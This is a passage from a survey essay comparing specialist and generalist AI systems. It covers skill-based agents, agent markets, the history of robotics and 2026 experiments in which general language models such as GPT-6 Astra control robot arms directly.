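A single agent can sometimes replace a group of agents by using a library of skills, each a short description with instructions for carrying it out. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) converted three small groups into single agents this way. One group had separate agents to break down a mathematics problem, solve it and check the answer, and its replacement did all three in one response. Accuracy changed by −2 to +4 percentage points, while the single agents used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half as long.

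These libraries contained only three or four skills. Li then gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, up to 200 skills and asked them to choose the right one for each request. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% with 200. Li describes this as a sudden drop beyond a critical size, though the fitted curves look more gradual, with accuracy at about 70% for 50 skills and a little over 40% for 100.

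Similar skills caused much of the trouble. With 20 clearly different skills, the models always chose correctly. When the library consisted of ten skills and a similar alternative to each, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. This is a problem for Drexler's scheme, which finds the service closest to a request. As developers add services, more of them will be close to any given request, and they will differ less from each other.

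Sorting skills into categories can help. A model that chooses among 14 categories and then among about 14 skills, with 95% accuracy at each stage, finds the correct one of nearly 200 skills about 90% of the time. Li's first tests of this approach were encouraging. But the skills were artificial and both models are old by 2026 standards, so the limit of about 20 may not apply to newer models.

### Specialists in a market

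Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, let agents bid for the right to act instead of using a coordinator. Each agent has a condition that determines when it can bid, and the highest bidder acts next. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its own action earns.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a checker bids 4, and they act in that order to earn a final reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, for a profit of 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the checker, also making 1. The checker pays 4 and receives the reward of 10, making 6. The planner therefore benefits from leaving the problem in a state that later agents will pay to work on. If there is no reward, the checker loses 4.

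Every agent also pays rent, and agents that run out of money are replaced. Rich agents produce new agents with slightly altered instructions. A new agent automatically bids a little more than its competitors at its first opportunity, so it gets to act at least once.

On a mathematics benchmark, a group of agents limited to short answers averaged 43.9% across runs, below the published score of 51.9% for the same model working alone without that limit. In its best run, the group improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. The method did better on financial research, where it averaged 52.5% and the single agent scored 45.0%.

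Each financial specialist had one tool, and Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to all of them to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists rose briefly after about 11 tasks, then fell back to one, while the specialists in company filings and web searches grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues think the specialists developed more precise rules for their own work, while the generalist's instructions became long and unfocused.

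### A bank of robot policies

Robots provide a better test of whether specialised weights help. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* trained a policy called A²-WLA for BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of long, simulated household tasks. Across 50 tasks, one shared model averaged 0.45 out of 1 and task-specialised policies averaged 0.58, with credit given for partly finished tasks.

On the full set of 100 tasks, a bank of several models scored 0.60 and completed 40.6% of attempts. The researchers then added a vision-language model as a coordinator that tracked the goal and worked out how to correct failures. With the coordinator and the learned corrections, the system completed 45.4% of attempts.

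These results favour specialists at deployment, although part of the bank's lead could come from having several trained models to choose from for each task. The tasks are also known in advance, which makes choosing a policy much easier than it would be in a real home. The specialists also began as a broad system, since A²-WLA contains a general vision-language model and was trained broadly on robot actions before it was specialised.

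### Whether these agents are really specialists

In most of the language-model experiments, the agents are one general model with different instructions. The market agents all share the same frozen weights, as do the agents within each small group that Li rewrote as a single agent. The single agent performed about as well as the groups, which suggests that the separate roles organised the work and did not depend on separate abilities. The generalist in the market used the same network as its competitors, with more tools and longer instructions, so its failure to take over is weak evidence about whether broadly trained models can displace narrow ones.

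Kim and colleagues also tested some groups that mixed different models. On the web-browsing benchmark, mixed groups with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than groups made entirely of the stronger model, and mixed groups that debated gained only 2 points. Strong workers also mattered more than a strong coordinator. But these were all general models of different strengths, so the experiment doesn't show how well specialists would work together.

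The experiments are relevant to the patchwork hypothesis because it allows the members to be copies of one model. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing the group with a single member that has the same tools and computing budget, and Kim and colleagues came close to doing this. Groups clearly outperformed the single member at financial analysis, but their results on the other five benchmarks ranged from small gains to large losses. The 2025 models therefore gained some abilities by working together, but did not gain anything close to general ability that the individual models lacked.

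To test whether generality can be built from narrow parts, researchers would have to combine specialists that had never been part of a broad model and give them tasks that none had trained for. The coordinator would also have to be narrow or assembled from narrow parts. That may be the hardest condition to meet, as it was for the services that build other services in Drexler's scheme.

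## The record in robotics, from planners to robot foundation models

Robotics researchers have changed their minds several times about whether to start with general ability or with particular skills. The best-known early mobile robot had a general planner and very little physical skill. In the 1980s some researchers started with skills instead, and for decades nearly all commercially successful robots were specialists. Since about 2022 many groups have trained broad models and then tuned them.

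### A general planner in a simple world

Between 1966 and 1972, a team at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera. It moved between a few rooms and pushed large blocks. Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by what had to be true beforehand and what the action would change. To push a box through a doorway, for example, Shakey had to be next to the box, and afterwards the box would be in the second room and no longer in the first. Like the General Problem Solver, STRIPS chose actions by working back from the goal.

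Shakey's planner was not specific to boxes. In one demonstration, Shakey had to push a block off a platform it couldn't climb. It found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the block off. It could also save a successful plan, replace the particular boxes and rooms with variables, and reuse the plan later as a single step. Shakey therefore started with a general method and accumulated routines later.

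Shakey's weakness was everything outside its planner. Its rooms had plain walls, flat floors and blocks with simple shapes, because its vision software couldn't cope with much else. For it to work in an ordinary kitchen, someone would have had to write down the conditions and effects of every action on soft, wet or breakable things, and the robot would have had to recognise all those things.

### Adding one behaviour at a time

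Rodney Brooks thought that robots like Shakey relied too much on internal models of the world. In 1986 he published the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot from layers that each connect its sensors to its motors. The lowest layer of his first robot kept it from bumping into things. Once that worked, he added a layer that made the robot wander, and then one that chose distant places and headed for them. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can replace the signals going into a lower one or block the signals coming out, but otherwise the lower layer keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the exploring layer fails.

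This is an almost pure version of the accumulation argument, because the robot works at every stage and never needs a general planner. By the end of the 1980s, Brooks's student Jonathan Connell had given a robot called Herbert enough behaviours to search offices for drink cans and collect them.

The approach did not get much further towards a general robot. Brooks had asked how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became too complex. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with the architecture, reported in 1991 that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so designers couldn't change one layer without thinking about the others. Each new behaviour might conflict with any existing one, and a person had to decide in advance which should take priority.

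Many designers compromised by putting a planner on top of simple behaviours. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose specialist vacuum-cleaning robot, the Roomba, sold in the millions from 2002.

Factory robots needed neither planning nor layers. In 1961 the first industrial robot, Unimate, began unloading hot metal parts at a General Motors plant by repeating a stored series of movements. The vast majority of industrial robots still work this way, according to *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026). Evan Beard has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Standard Bots, which sells learning robots to manufacturers. A panel summary from Stanford also describes many of today's working robots as specialists designed for narrow tasks and controlled environments.

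Specialists therefore came first in commercial robotics by a wide margin, but their stored movements are of little use in building a generalist. A welding program lists positions for one arm and one car body, and nothing in it would help another robot fold a shirt.

### A language model with a library of skills

By 2022 robots could learn skills that adapted to camera images, and Google researchers used a language model to choose among such skills. Their system, SayCan, had a list of 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model estimated how likely each description was as the next step in carrying out the user's request. A second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at each skill from where it was. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest result.

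Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink. The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. It then adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of actions for 84% of 101 requests and completed 74% of the requests. In a real kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence for 81% but completed only 60%. The language model's knowledge carried over to the new room better than the robot's physical skills did.

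SayCan used a language model with 540 billion weights, trained on a huge range of text, to choose from a growing library of skills. This resembles the accumulation argument put into practice, but the language model was a generalist, and the skills weren't really separate specialists either. To avoid training hundreds of networks, the researchers trained shared networks that took the skill's description as an input. The library was closer to a list of instructions that a multi-task robot controller could follow.

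### One model for many robots

The next systems did without the list. In late 2022 Google published RT-1, a single network trained on about 130,000 demonstrations covering more than 700 instructions. RT-2, in 2023, started from a model already trained on images and text from the web. Google trained it to output robot movements as strings of numbers, the same way it output words. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 could choose a toy dinosaur, although no robot demonstration had taught it what "extinct" meant. Google called this kind of system a vision-language-action model.

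Vision-language-action models were still the leading approach in November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from that year's Conference on Robot Learning. Developers mostly tune them on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Some add videos of people at work, simulations or reinforcement learning.

Such recordings are slow to collect, so laboratories began to share them. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers trained RT-1's network on a large part of this data and sent it to several laboratories, which compared it with their own methods. The shared model did better at four of the five laboratories that had little data of their own. On average, its success rate was about 50% higher than that of the local methods.

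Where data were plentiful, however, the small network, with 35 million weights, did no better with the pooled data than with the local robot's data alone. A version of RT-2 with 55 billion weights did improve. The small network may have lacked the capacity to learn from so many robots at once, much as Reed and colleagues suspected of Gato. Pooling also helps less when a laboratory already has enough data to learn the shared part of its tasks.

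### How much task data broad training saves

Open X-Embodiment compared models at different laboratories, which made it hard to control the conditions. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* used blind trials to estimate the benefit of broad training more precisely. On five difficult simulated tasks absent from pretraining, a tuned broad model did about as well as a specialist trained from scratch, with less than 30% of the demonstrations. When the task was to set a breakfast table with a real robot, a broad model tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a specialist trained on all of them, which never completed the task.

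Pretraining reduces the total data needed only when it is reused across many tasks. If a new task takes ten hours of demonstrations from scratch and three after pretraining, each task saves seven hours, so it takes about 243 tasks to make up for the 1,700 hours of pretraining data. A company that needs a robot to do only one job, and would have to collect all the data itself, would need far less data to train a specialist.

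Broad training also made the robots less sensitive to change. The researchers compared the tuned broad model with the specialist on 16 simulated tasks that had been part of pretraining. The broad model was clearly better on only 3 tasks under familiar conditions, but on 10 when the researchers altered the conditions.

The Toyota team also varied the amount of pretraining. When they tuned the model on only 15% of the task demonstrations, performance improved every time they added pretraining data. A model with less pretraining could be good enough if there were plenty of demonstrations. The bound derived by Maurer and colleagues suggests this pattern, since adding training tasks reduces only one part of the error.

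The tuned models weren't always better. On the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the broad model did substantially worse after tuning, succeeding only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. After the trials, the researchers discovered that they had scaled the pretraining data incorrectly, which may have lowered the untuned model's scores. Its weak results on the real robot are therefore not strong evidence against using broad models without tuning.

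### A generalist that learned from its own specialists

Physical Intelligence says that its latest model, π0.7, no longer needs tuning for each task. The company had previously used reinforcement learning to turn π0.6, a generalist, into specialists that made espresso, built boxes or folded laundry. In the company's own tests, Ai and colleagues found that a single π0.7 model was competitive with all of these specialists, and that it built more boxes and folded more loads of varied laundry per hour. On other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it performed nearly as well as specialists tuned on demonstrations.

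Part of the explanation is that π0.7 had learned from the specialists' recordings. A version trained without any of the recordings that earlier models had made during evaluations did worse on every task in this comparison, particularly in speed. Some of those recordings came from models other than the RL specialists, so the test doesn't isolate what the specialists contributed. As with the language models of Ma and colleagues, development went from a generalist to specialists and back to a generalist.

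Learning from such mixed recordings is difficult because a network that copies good and bad attempts alike may end up doing something in between. The labels help because developers can then prompt the robot to work quickly, to top quality and without mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of human demonstrations, and on all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding worse demonstrations could make models trained without labels worse.

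They also tested breadth more directly by training two models on equal amounts of robot data. They removed the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks from the first model's training, and a random 20% from the second's. The first model did much worse on short tasks that neither had practised. This is some of the best evidence in robotics that variety itself helps, because most comparisons between broad and narrow training also change the amount of data.

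The model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who knew the smaller robots but had never folded a shirt with the large arms. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the large arms, while operators of the small robots had often tilted the gripper.

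π0.7 needed a person's coaching to do longer unfamiliar tasks, such as loading the air fryer. The team then trained another model on the coach's instructions, and this model could direct the robot about as well as the person had. The robot could already perform the separate movements and mainly lacked the ability to put them in order, which is the kind of ability Minsky and Papert emphasised.

Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a task is really unfamiliar, because their data cover so many scenes and movements.

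### Breadth without language

Most VLAs get much of their breadth from text and images on the web. The company Generalist has tried to get it from physical work instead. It pays people to do jobs in homes, warehouses and factories using hand-held grippers with cameras, then trains a model on the recordings. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese news report, gives the company's results and points out that all the main figures come from Generalist. The company has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce them.

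Generalist says that GEN-0, its November 2025 model, learned from more than 270,000 hours of recordings. It reports that a version with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving, while versions with 7 billion or more applied what they had learned to new tasks. This resembles the difference between the small and large models in Open X-Embodiment. GEN-1, from April 2026, used more than 500,000 hours of data. Its average success rate on a set of simple tasks was 99% after about an hour of robot data on those tasks, up from 64% for GEN-0.

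GEN-1.5 followed in August. The company claims the model can attempt a new task after watching one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its weights. Its average success rate on ten such tasks was 59%. This rose to 83% with about five minutes of demonstrations and ten updates to the weights. In another test, the robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

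Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic but said that the value of a single demonstration depends on how much the new task differs from the training data. For example, when someone shows a model how to open a jar, its training data may already include thousands of other jars.

If the claims are accurate, they support broad training before specialisation and offer some evidence about what that training must include. Generalist reports that it trained about 99% of GEN-1's weights from scratch, so a model might learn broad manipulation skills without first learning from the web, although it would still lack much of the knowledge that let RT-2 recognise an extinct animal.

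### Practising many tasks together

Training on demonstrations rarely makes a robot reliable enough to use, so developers often let it practise by reinforcement learning, usually one task at a time. Korniak and colleagues tested whether a generalist could practise many tasks together and remain a generalist.

They used simulated homes in which π0.5 had to pick up an object. The smallest training set had one object in one scene, and the largest had 12 objects in 12 scenes each, or 144 tasks. In each of ten rounds, the robot made 20 attempts at every task and then learned from the results. The researchers compared three ways of learning:

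1. The policy imitates its own successful attempts.
2. The policy stays as it is, but a second network, called a critic, learns to estimate how well each action will turn out. The policy proposes 32 possible actions and the robot takes the one the critic rates highest.
3. The critic's estimates are used to retrain the policy itself.

All three improved performance on the training tasks. With several tasks, retraining the policy with a critic scored 43 to 50 percentage points higher than imitation, and using the critic only to choose actions scored 15 to 21 points higher. The single-task experts' slight lead may have been larger on the more varied LIBERO tasks. The second method produced the 2.9-fold reduction in gradient steps from practising 16 tasks together.

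The methods differed more on tasks outside the training set. With few training tasks, the methods with a critic caused forgetting, but as the number of tasks grew, they produced large gains on new scenes and objects, while imitation improved much less. A company that has its robots practise one task at a time may therefore get a slightly better specialist but lose some of the generality it started with.

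The kind of variety mattered too. Training a robot on one object in up to 16 scenes hardly helped it with new objects, while training it on more objects improved results on both new objects and new scenes. A new scene mostly looks different, but a new object may need a different grip.

The gains varied by object. When the critic chose actions, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% as the training set grew from 64 tasks to 144. The added tasks included similar shapes, such as soap dispensers. Success with forks and knives levelled off at 64 tasks, perhaps because the objects added later were not much like cutlery. Retraining the policy worked best on average, but even with 144 tasks the retrained policy succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, far below the untuned model. The critic could identify a good grip on an unfamiliar shape, but the retrained policy had become less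 likely to generate one.

The generalisation in this study therefore looks more like an ability to handle objects similar to the practised ones than an ability to handle any object. The researchers also chose only tasks that π0.5 could already do sometimes.

### Making a generalist smaller and faster

A robot that inserts plugs all day needs to react quickly but doesn't need to know how to fold laundry. *FIERCE* uses a generalist to start off a small specialist for such a job, and is mainly about how to guide the specialist's practice afterwards.

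The difficulty is that success or failure at the end says little about which movements were good. Pushing a crooked plug harder moves it closer to the socket but may jam it, while pulling back to straighten it looks like a step backwards. *FIERCE* trains a large evaluator to estimate both progress and the risk of eventual failure. At each step the reward is roughly

final result + increase in progress − β × risk of failure − time cost,

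where β sets how heavily the risk counts, and the final result is added only at the end. Pulling the plug back loses some progress but can earn a better total by reducing the risk. The finished specialist runs without the evaluator.

On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the evaluator gave a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one about 82% of the time, compared with about 81% for the best competing method. In two tasks on a real robot, putting a peg in a hole and stacking cups, each method had 300 practice attempts. Each method had only one training run per task, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

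Even this specialist relies partly on broader training. It processes images with a small network that was already trained on a wide range of pictures and stays unchanged while the specialist trains on its task.

### Which robots to build

In 2026, two teams at IROS, a large robotics conference, debated whether robots should be generalists or specialists. The moderators, Ken Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy, defined a generalist as a robot that can do everything a human can, and a specialist as one that does specific tasks quickly and reliably. Matthew Mason, a longtime Carnegie Mellon University roboticist, argued for specialists and later published his case.

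In *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, Mason (2026) describes each robot as covering a region of the universe of all tasks. A welding robot covers a small region and a humanoid would cover a large one. Animals cover regions too, and an octopus can do some things that people can't. Nobody thinks that every animal should be a human. Mason concludes that the right mix of generalists and specialists depends on the job. In a kitchen, the cook is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are specialists. He regards building only humanoids as a return to science fiction, where robots looked like people before engineers discovered how many other kinds were useful.

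The opposing team was Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu. Mason's argument is strong against replacing every machine with a humanoid, but few people who favour broad training need to defend that. A dishwasher is a specialist mainly because of its body. Software can be much broader than the robot it controls, as when π0.7 moved from small arms to large ones. Mason's animal examples don't settle whether specialists or generalists come first either, since a species can't download skills from another species and then specialise.

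McCormick and Beard make a commercial case for starting narrow. In their account, some companies hope for a "giant leap" to a robot that can do anything, while others take small steps towards more variable work. A robot might first handle identical parts in a closed cell, then varied parts, then varied parts in a room full of people. Each installation earns money and shows the developers where the model fails. Beard's company has bet on this strategy, but the argument is still reasonable, because a robot that succeeds 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks isn't ready for most production lines. However, it concerns the order in which companies sell robots for different jobs, and a company could take small steps with a model trained broadly from the beginning.

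Companies also disagree about how many models a robot should have. Response.jp's *テスラ・Agility・PIなど、ヒューマノイド開発企業が AI 設計思想を議論…GTC 2026* (2026), a Japanese report on a panel at an Nvidia conference, describes four designs. Tesla wants one model that turns camera images directly into movements, and hopes to use the same intelligence in cars and humanoids. Physical Intelligence favours a hierarchy that breaks tasks into parts. Skild AI puts the hierarchy inside one model that can control many kinds of robot body, while Hexagon coordinates several models. The robot policy bank and its coordinator resemble Hexagon's design.

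None of these designs has yet produced a robot that can do whatever a household asks. ChinaTalk's reporters found that a year of progress was hard for non-experts to notice at the November conference, despite better benchmark scores. One roboticist had told them the year before that finishing a general robot brain would be only about a fifth of the work needed to have an impact on the world.

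## General-purpose language models controlling robots

Until recently, robots that could do several tasks relied on a planner, a set of behaviours or a network built for robots. In 2026, researchers began to give control to general language models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, which companies sell mainly for writing, programming and office work. If such a model can operate a robot arm without robot training, that strongly supports training broadly first.

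Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, call this arrangement "LLM as policy", where LLM stands for large language model. The language model must control the robot without a trained policy in between and without being tuned on robot tasks for the test. SayCan doesn't meet the first condition because its language model only chose among trained skills, and a VLA doesn't meet the second because it is tuned on robot tasks.

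### One cycle of control

Zhang and colleagues tested language models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. If the task were to put a block in a bowl, each cycle would go as follows:

1. Software sends the model three camera images, the positions of both grippers, the joint angles and the number of steps left. The model also has the instruction and a text record of everything so far, but it keeps only the two most recent sets of images.
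2. The model works out what to do and requests a movement. It might ask for the right gripper to be open, pointing down and 5 cm above the block.
3. Ordinary geometry software checks whether the arm can get there and calculates how the joints should move. If the position is out of reach, the model receives an error message and the robot stays still.
4. The arm moves. The model then receives new images and the distance between the position it requested and the one the gripper reached.

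The model can make up to 100 such requests per attempt, or give up. It has no ready-made command for picking something up, so it must choose the height, the angle and when to close the gripper.

Each cycle is slow. Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on a real robot in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, and Astra took an average of 19 seconds per cycle and 397 seconds per task. A much smaller model took 6.2 seconds per cycle on the same tasks, so Astra probably spent most of its 19 seconds computing rather than moving the arm. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, reports that its specialised MolmoAct 2 takes about 0.18 seconds to choose an action, about a hundredth of Astra's cycle time.

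A robot can wait 19 seconds before moving a block on a table, but not while it is losing its balance. *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), estimates that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. When they answered without reasoning first, language models issued between 0.2 and 0.4 commands a second. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the models generated their responses, so the results show what a model could do if it were fast enough.

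### From July to September 2026

In a study published in July, Berman and colleagues had several language models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several never succeeded. The robotics publication Understanding Robots compares the 5.5% with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised VLA. Newer language models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones, even when they failed to finish the task.

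The models did better when they could use other software. In June, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Claude on programming a robot dog. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 was at least ten times faster than a human team had been in 2025 at every step the team completed. But it still had trouble guiding a beach ball back to the start, which takes precise control.

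OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had been testing models on placing a block in a bowl. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra and the older GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo, which is much broader than that one easy task, giving each model 2,100 attempts. Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.88%. Both models used the same software to turn requests into movements, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

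Astra also scored higher than all 40 robot policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%, and π0.5 averaged 6.91%. In a separate comparison by Nvidia, an agent built on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time and the best specialised model 51%, according to Infobae, citing Fortune. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that this test was also run in simulation. Because Nvidia tested an agent, the software around Astra may have contributed to the agent's lead.

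Other companies' general models have also improved, though unevenly. On a two-armed version of RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, Pikus and colleagues measured scores of 72.2% for Astra and 61.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *ManipScope* (2026), Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. *ManipScope* also shows that a few attempts are weak evidence, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%.

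The robot policies in these comparisons are specialists only relative to Astra. Most are VLAs, which were also trained broadly but are far smaller. Understanding Robots puts the largest VLAs in wide use at about 15 billion weights, compared with an estimated several trillion for a model like Astra. The scores therefore compare a very large general model with small general models that have had robot training, so they can't separate the effects of breadth and size.

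### Understanding the task and carrying it out

Astra's lead on RoboDojo comes from two of the benchmark's five categories. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded in each.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.00 | 2.08 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 |

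Astra did best when the hard part was working out what to do. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while the best public policy managed 4.7%. It solved an equation with blocks in 40% of attempts, and no public policy solved it at all. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which one policy did in 59.3% of attempts. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for a public policy, and once knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but failed all 50 attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 90%.

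The comparison slightly favours the language models, because they received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, but the robot policies did not. The descriptions might have helped most with the tasks that are hard to understand.

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) deliberately targeted weaknesses with simulated tasks that are easy to understand but require the robot to line things up exactly or turn an object while moving it. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. On real robots, with no demonstrations to learn from, it succeeded 40% of the time. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. Zhou and colleagues also saw it choose unsafe grips, and Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe movements damaged equipment in their own hardware tests.

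Results can differ even between tests of nominally the same ability. DM0.5 beat Astra on RoboDojo's memory tasks. But in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) at another set of memory tasks, which included counting and keeping track of objects. The best trained policy on the leaderboard for those tasks reached 60.8%.

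*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for Astra. VICTR is a method that helps π0.5 with unfamiliar tasks by showing it the most relevant piece of a recorded demonstration at each step. In a pilot study, the researchers had Astra control the same real robot on the easiest and hardest of their unfamiliar tasks, with five attempts per condition. Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts with demonstrations and one of five without. It never sorted a set of items into their containers.

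Macesanu and colleagues observed that Astra always identified the right objects and recovered well from surprises. When the square pushed the peg out of place, for example, Astra reached further and tried again. But it chose poor grips for an object's shape and misjudged heights. They conclude that robot-specific policies are still better at physical execution. The scores alone are not enough to show this, because VICTR's average of 23.8% covers all eight unfamiliar tasks and Astra attempted only two. The conclusion agrees, however, with the much larger RoboDojo results on precision.

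### How much the harness matters

As in ARC-AGI-3, a model's score depends heavily on its harness. Pikus and colleagues gave Astra ten real tasks, with 30 attempts in total. It succeeded in 96.7% of them with their harness and in 36.7% with Robocurve's. Their harness uses a separate vision network to outline the objects that Astra names, then uses depth cameras to calculate where those objects are, so Astra doesn't have to judge distances from pictures. MolmoAct 2, a VLA, succeeded in 33.3% of attempts at the same tasks, so Astra did far better than it with Pikus and colleagues' harness but only about as well with Robocurve's.

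The number of steps a model can take matters as much. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% on RoboDojo, more than three times the figure from Zhang and colleagues. Before the test, Astra used the benchmark's training demonstrations to write notes and small programs for itself. During the test, it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. With the same notes and programs, the higher limit roughly tripled its success compared with the usual limit, because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again.

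Letting Astra see the demonstrations is reasonable, since developers of robot policies also train on them. The longer limit makes comparison harder, because the published scores of those policies come from tests with the usual limit. Persistence is also less useful outside a simulator, because a real robot can break what it is holding or wear out, and people may not want to wait. In the same study, extra steps were much harder to turn into success on real robots.

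Demonstrations don't always help. Astra's overall success fell when Zhang and colleagues showed it one example of each task in 340 matched trials. In the study with the longer limit, Astra's notes raised success on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but they helped less when the test tasks differed from the demonstrations. A robot policy's skill similarly depends on how well its training covers the task.

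### Speed, cost and the case for a local specialist

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-Astra controlled a simulated robot that had to cross a lift lobby and press the call button. It succeeded in all 30 attempts from the standard starting point, but took about 17 minutes on average when it had only the basic controls. With a detailed record of one earlier success, including the images, commands and joint positions, it took a little over five minutes. A text description of the robot didn't make it faster.

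Specialised models are much quicker at simple jobs. Generalist showed its specialised model, GEN-1.5, removing a sheet of paper covering a bowl before putting a block inside. A day later, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could do this too, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for GEN-1.5.

The real tasks set by Pikus and colleagues cost an average of $4.87 each with Astra. Harder tasks can cost more. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 50 RoboDojo attempts used 1.132 billion tokens. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb of about a dollar per million tokens, which puts the cost at roughly $23 per attempt. The cost fell to about $12 when π0.5 was used for part of the work.

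Sharing the work can also improve results. Together, Astra and π0.5 succeeded in 48% of attempts on selected RoboDojo tasks. Astra corrected π0.5 when it went for the wrong object and moved the gripper into a good position, and π0.5 then carried out the contact. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that language models supervising a VLA made it worse on average, although the strongest ones already helped with tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. By the autumn, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that having Astra review each of π0.5's proposed movements worked substantially better than using either alone, but was also expensive.

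A humanoid robot needs a separate controller to keep it upright between Astra's decisions. With trained controllers handling the body, Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks.

Astra also runs on remote servers, so a robot that depends on it stops working when the connection fails. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that for this reason robots would probably need a small local model. He also thinks Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually both reason and control movement well.

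In the essay *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT researcher Isola (2026) argues that robot skills could spread faster if the model ran remotely. Developers now adapt a model to each kind of robot, which is slow. A language model could instead operate any robot whose sensors and motors are accessible over the internet, and every such robot would improve whenever the model did. Isola grants that dedicated systems still perform far better, but thinks a mediocre controller could spread very quickly if it worked on every machine.

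### Could robot data explain the result?

Astra's results would mean something different if OpenAI had trained it on robotics data. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description broad enough to include recordings of robots or practice in a simulator. OpenAI also had a robotics team at the time, so it had a reason to collect such data and people who knew how.

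The size of the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra fits this explanation. Experiments by Pikus and colleagues show that a modest amount of practice could produce such a jump. They started with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that succeeded in 16.7% of their real-world tasks. It usually planned correctly, naming the right objects and order in 95% of the simulated scenes they examined. But only 36% of its movement requests were correct. Many specified positions that the arm couldn't reach, and others stopped the gripper above the object.

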